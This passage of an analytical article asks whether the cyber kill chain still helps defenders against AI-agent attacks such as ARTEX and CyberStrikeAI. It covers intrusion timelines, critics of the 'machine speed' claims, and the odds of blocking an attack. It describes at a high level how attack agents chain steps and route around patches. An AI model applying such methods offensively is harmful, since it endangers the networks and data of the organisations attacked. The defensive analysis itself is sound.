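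His estimates for human attackers gave defenders plenty of time to respond. After the break-in, he allowed one to two weeks or more for exploring the network, two days for exploiting internal systems, one to three days for gaining high privileges and four hours for lateral movement. That adds up to roughly 10 to 19 days before the attacker starts on the target system. A security team that needs three hours to respond to an alarm could miss several early signs and still be in time. At the internet provider, the defenders contained the intrusion within a few hours, which is quick by ordinary standards, but the attackers had been querying subscriber records since the seventh minute.

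Security companies report the same change more generally. Microsoft warns that AI has cut the time attackers need after a break-in to minutes (Coker, *Microsoft*, 2026). Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, which tracked 26 agentic adversaries in 30 days, gives a similar assessment (Nicole, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, 2026). The frameworks can work too fast for people to identify, assess and react to an attack in time, according to Cisco Talos (*ARTEX and beyond*, 2026). The company recommends having tested plans for containing intrusions and using AI to help defenders respond.

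All three companies sell security products, and not everybody accepts their account. In the blog post *Machine Speed is a lie*, MalwareTech (2026), the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, points out that attacks have run automatically since the Morris worm of 1988. He argues that defences which prevent an attack work at any speed and don't need AI. This is a strong reply, because speed mainly weakens the measures in Hutchins and colleagues' grid that depend on somebody noticing and responding. Measures that deny the attacker a step, such as a patch or a second login factor, are in place before the attack begins.

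A traditional worm follows a fixed program, so patching the flaw it uses can stop it completely. An AI agent blocked by the same patch may look for a password instead. Preventive measures therefore have to cover other routes too, or at least slow the agent enough for defenders to respond.

Parts of an AI-assisted attack can still be slow. In the CyberStrikeAI campaign against educational institutions, the attackers broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then waited two weeks before installing the agent. The agent spent about five hours mapping the network, and later took less than an hour to move between machines, extract credentials and export a database. But the attackers didn't control the main administrator accounts until three or four days after installing the agent, so the defenders had well over two weeks to find the intrusion, about as long as Malone allowed for a human attacker.

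Speed can also make an intruder easier to notice. Trent cites press comments that put the ARTEX group's pace at more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with about 40 for a person typing. If the figure covers several intrusions at once, the pace in each would be lower, but probably still unusual. But Amazon executives say that attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*).

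### What stages are still useful for

Defenders can still use a stage or tactic label to decide where to act, even if the attacker's activities overlap. At the internet provider, the relay was a command-and-control problem, which network administrators can address by restricting connections between servers. Limiting what each application can read would address the database queries. Neither measure depends on which activity started first.

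The kill chain has also helped stop a kind of attack that its critics say it fits badly. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) describes how Lockheed Martin's staff used the model to repel an intruder who had entered the company's network in 2011 with genuine credentials. Their director of cybersecurity admitted, "We almost missed it", because they had at first taken the intruder for a new colleague. This is a single success, reported by the company that invented the model, and the near miss also supports the critics. But it shows that defenders can still use the later stages against an intruder who has a stolen password.

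Labels also let readers roughly compare DeepMind's tests in 2025 with Irregular's in 2026, which used different tasks but similar categories. An outcome alone, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy, gives much less information. A tester who had labelled the model's actions could say where it had trouble.

None of these uses requires an attacker to follow the stages in order. Microsoft acknowledges in its kill chain guide that attackers don't always go through every stage. The Golden Gate Institute assumes a standard sequence for each category of attack, but notes that scams aimed at getting money or passwords directly from a person involve no lateral movement or privilege escalation. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* still describes the stages as what attackers "must complete", which encourages people to read them as a fixed sequence. For evaluating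 AI, it is better to treat them as a list of things to look for, any of which may be absent or occur many times.

### Has kill chain prevention become practical?

Howard (2026), a long-standing supporter of the kill chain, thinks AI has made it more useful. In *The Kill Chain Rises from the Dead*, he writes that a year earlier he would have called kill chain prevention a failed strategy for most organisations, because only the largest could afford the work. Defenders had to collect each hacking group's procedures, turn them into rules for every security product and make sure the rules didn't disrupt the business.

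Howard gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that Tidal Cyber, a start-up, used a language model to extract about 20,000 examples of procedures from public reports, and procedures are much easier to turn into rules than broad techniques. He also thinks that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit flaws has made company boards more willing to let software deploy defences automatically, even if it sometimes breaks things. He advises Tidal Cyber, so he has an interest in the first claim, and he offers no data for the second.

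He also thinks the task is smaller than most people believe. Starting from about 190 groups in ATT&CK and 300 others tracked by companies such as Microsoft, he estimates that between 1,000 and 1,500 campaigns are active on any day. Each may have thousands of victims, but the attackers reuse the same playbook until somebody forces them to change it. A mature group's campaign has 20 to 60 steps, and the defender needs to block only one.

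That last claim depends heavily on whether the attacker has alternatives. If an attack has 20 necessary steps and the defender has an independent 5 per cent chance of blocking each one, the attack fails 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the attacker has two ways of completing every step and can safely try both, the defender has to block both, and the attack fails only about 5 per cent of the time. Real attacks probably fall between these figures, because some steps have many substitutes and others have none.

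Howard wrote in spring 2026, before ARTEX appeared in July. His count of playbooks assumes that attackers repeat themselves, but an agent can put together a different sequence for each victim. The collection of procedures should stay useful longer than the count, since the agents observed so far have mostly used familiar techniques, in whatever order. It will help most where defenders can use it to write rules for actions that many routes share, such as extracting an administrator's credentials, because they can block those actions without predicting the agent's route.
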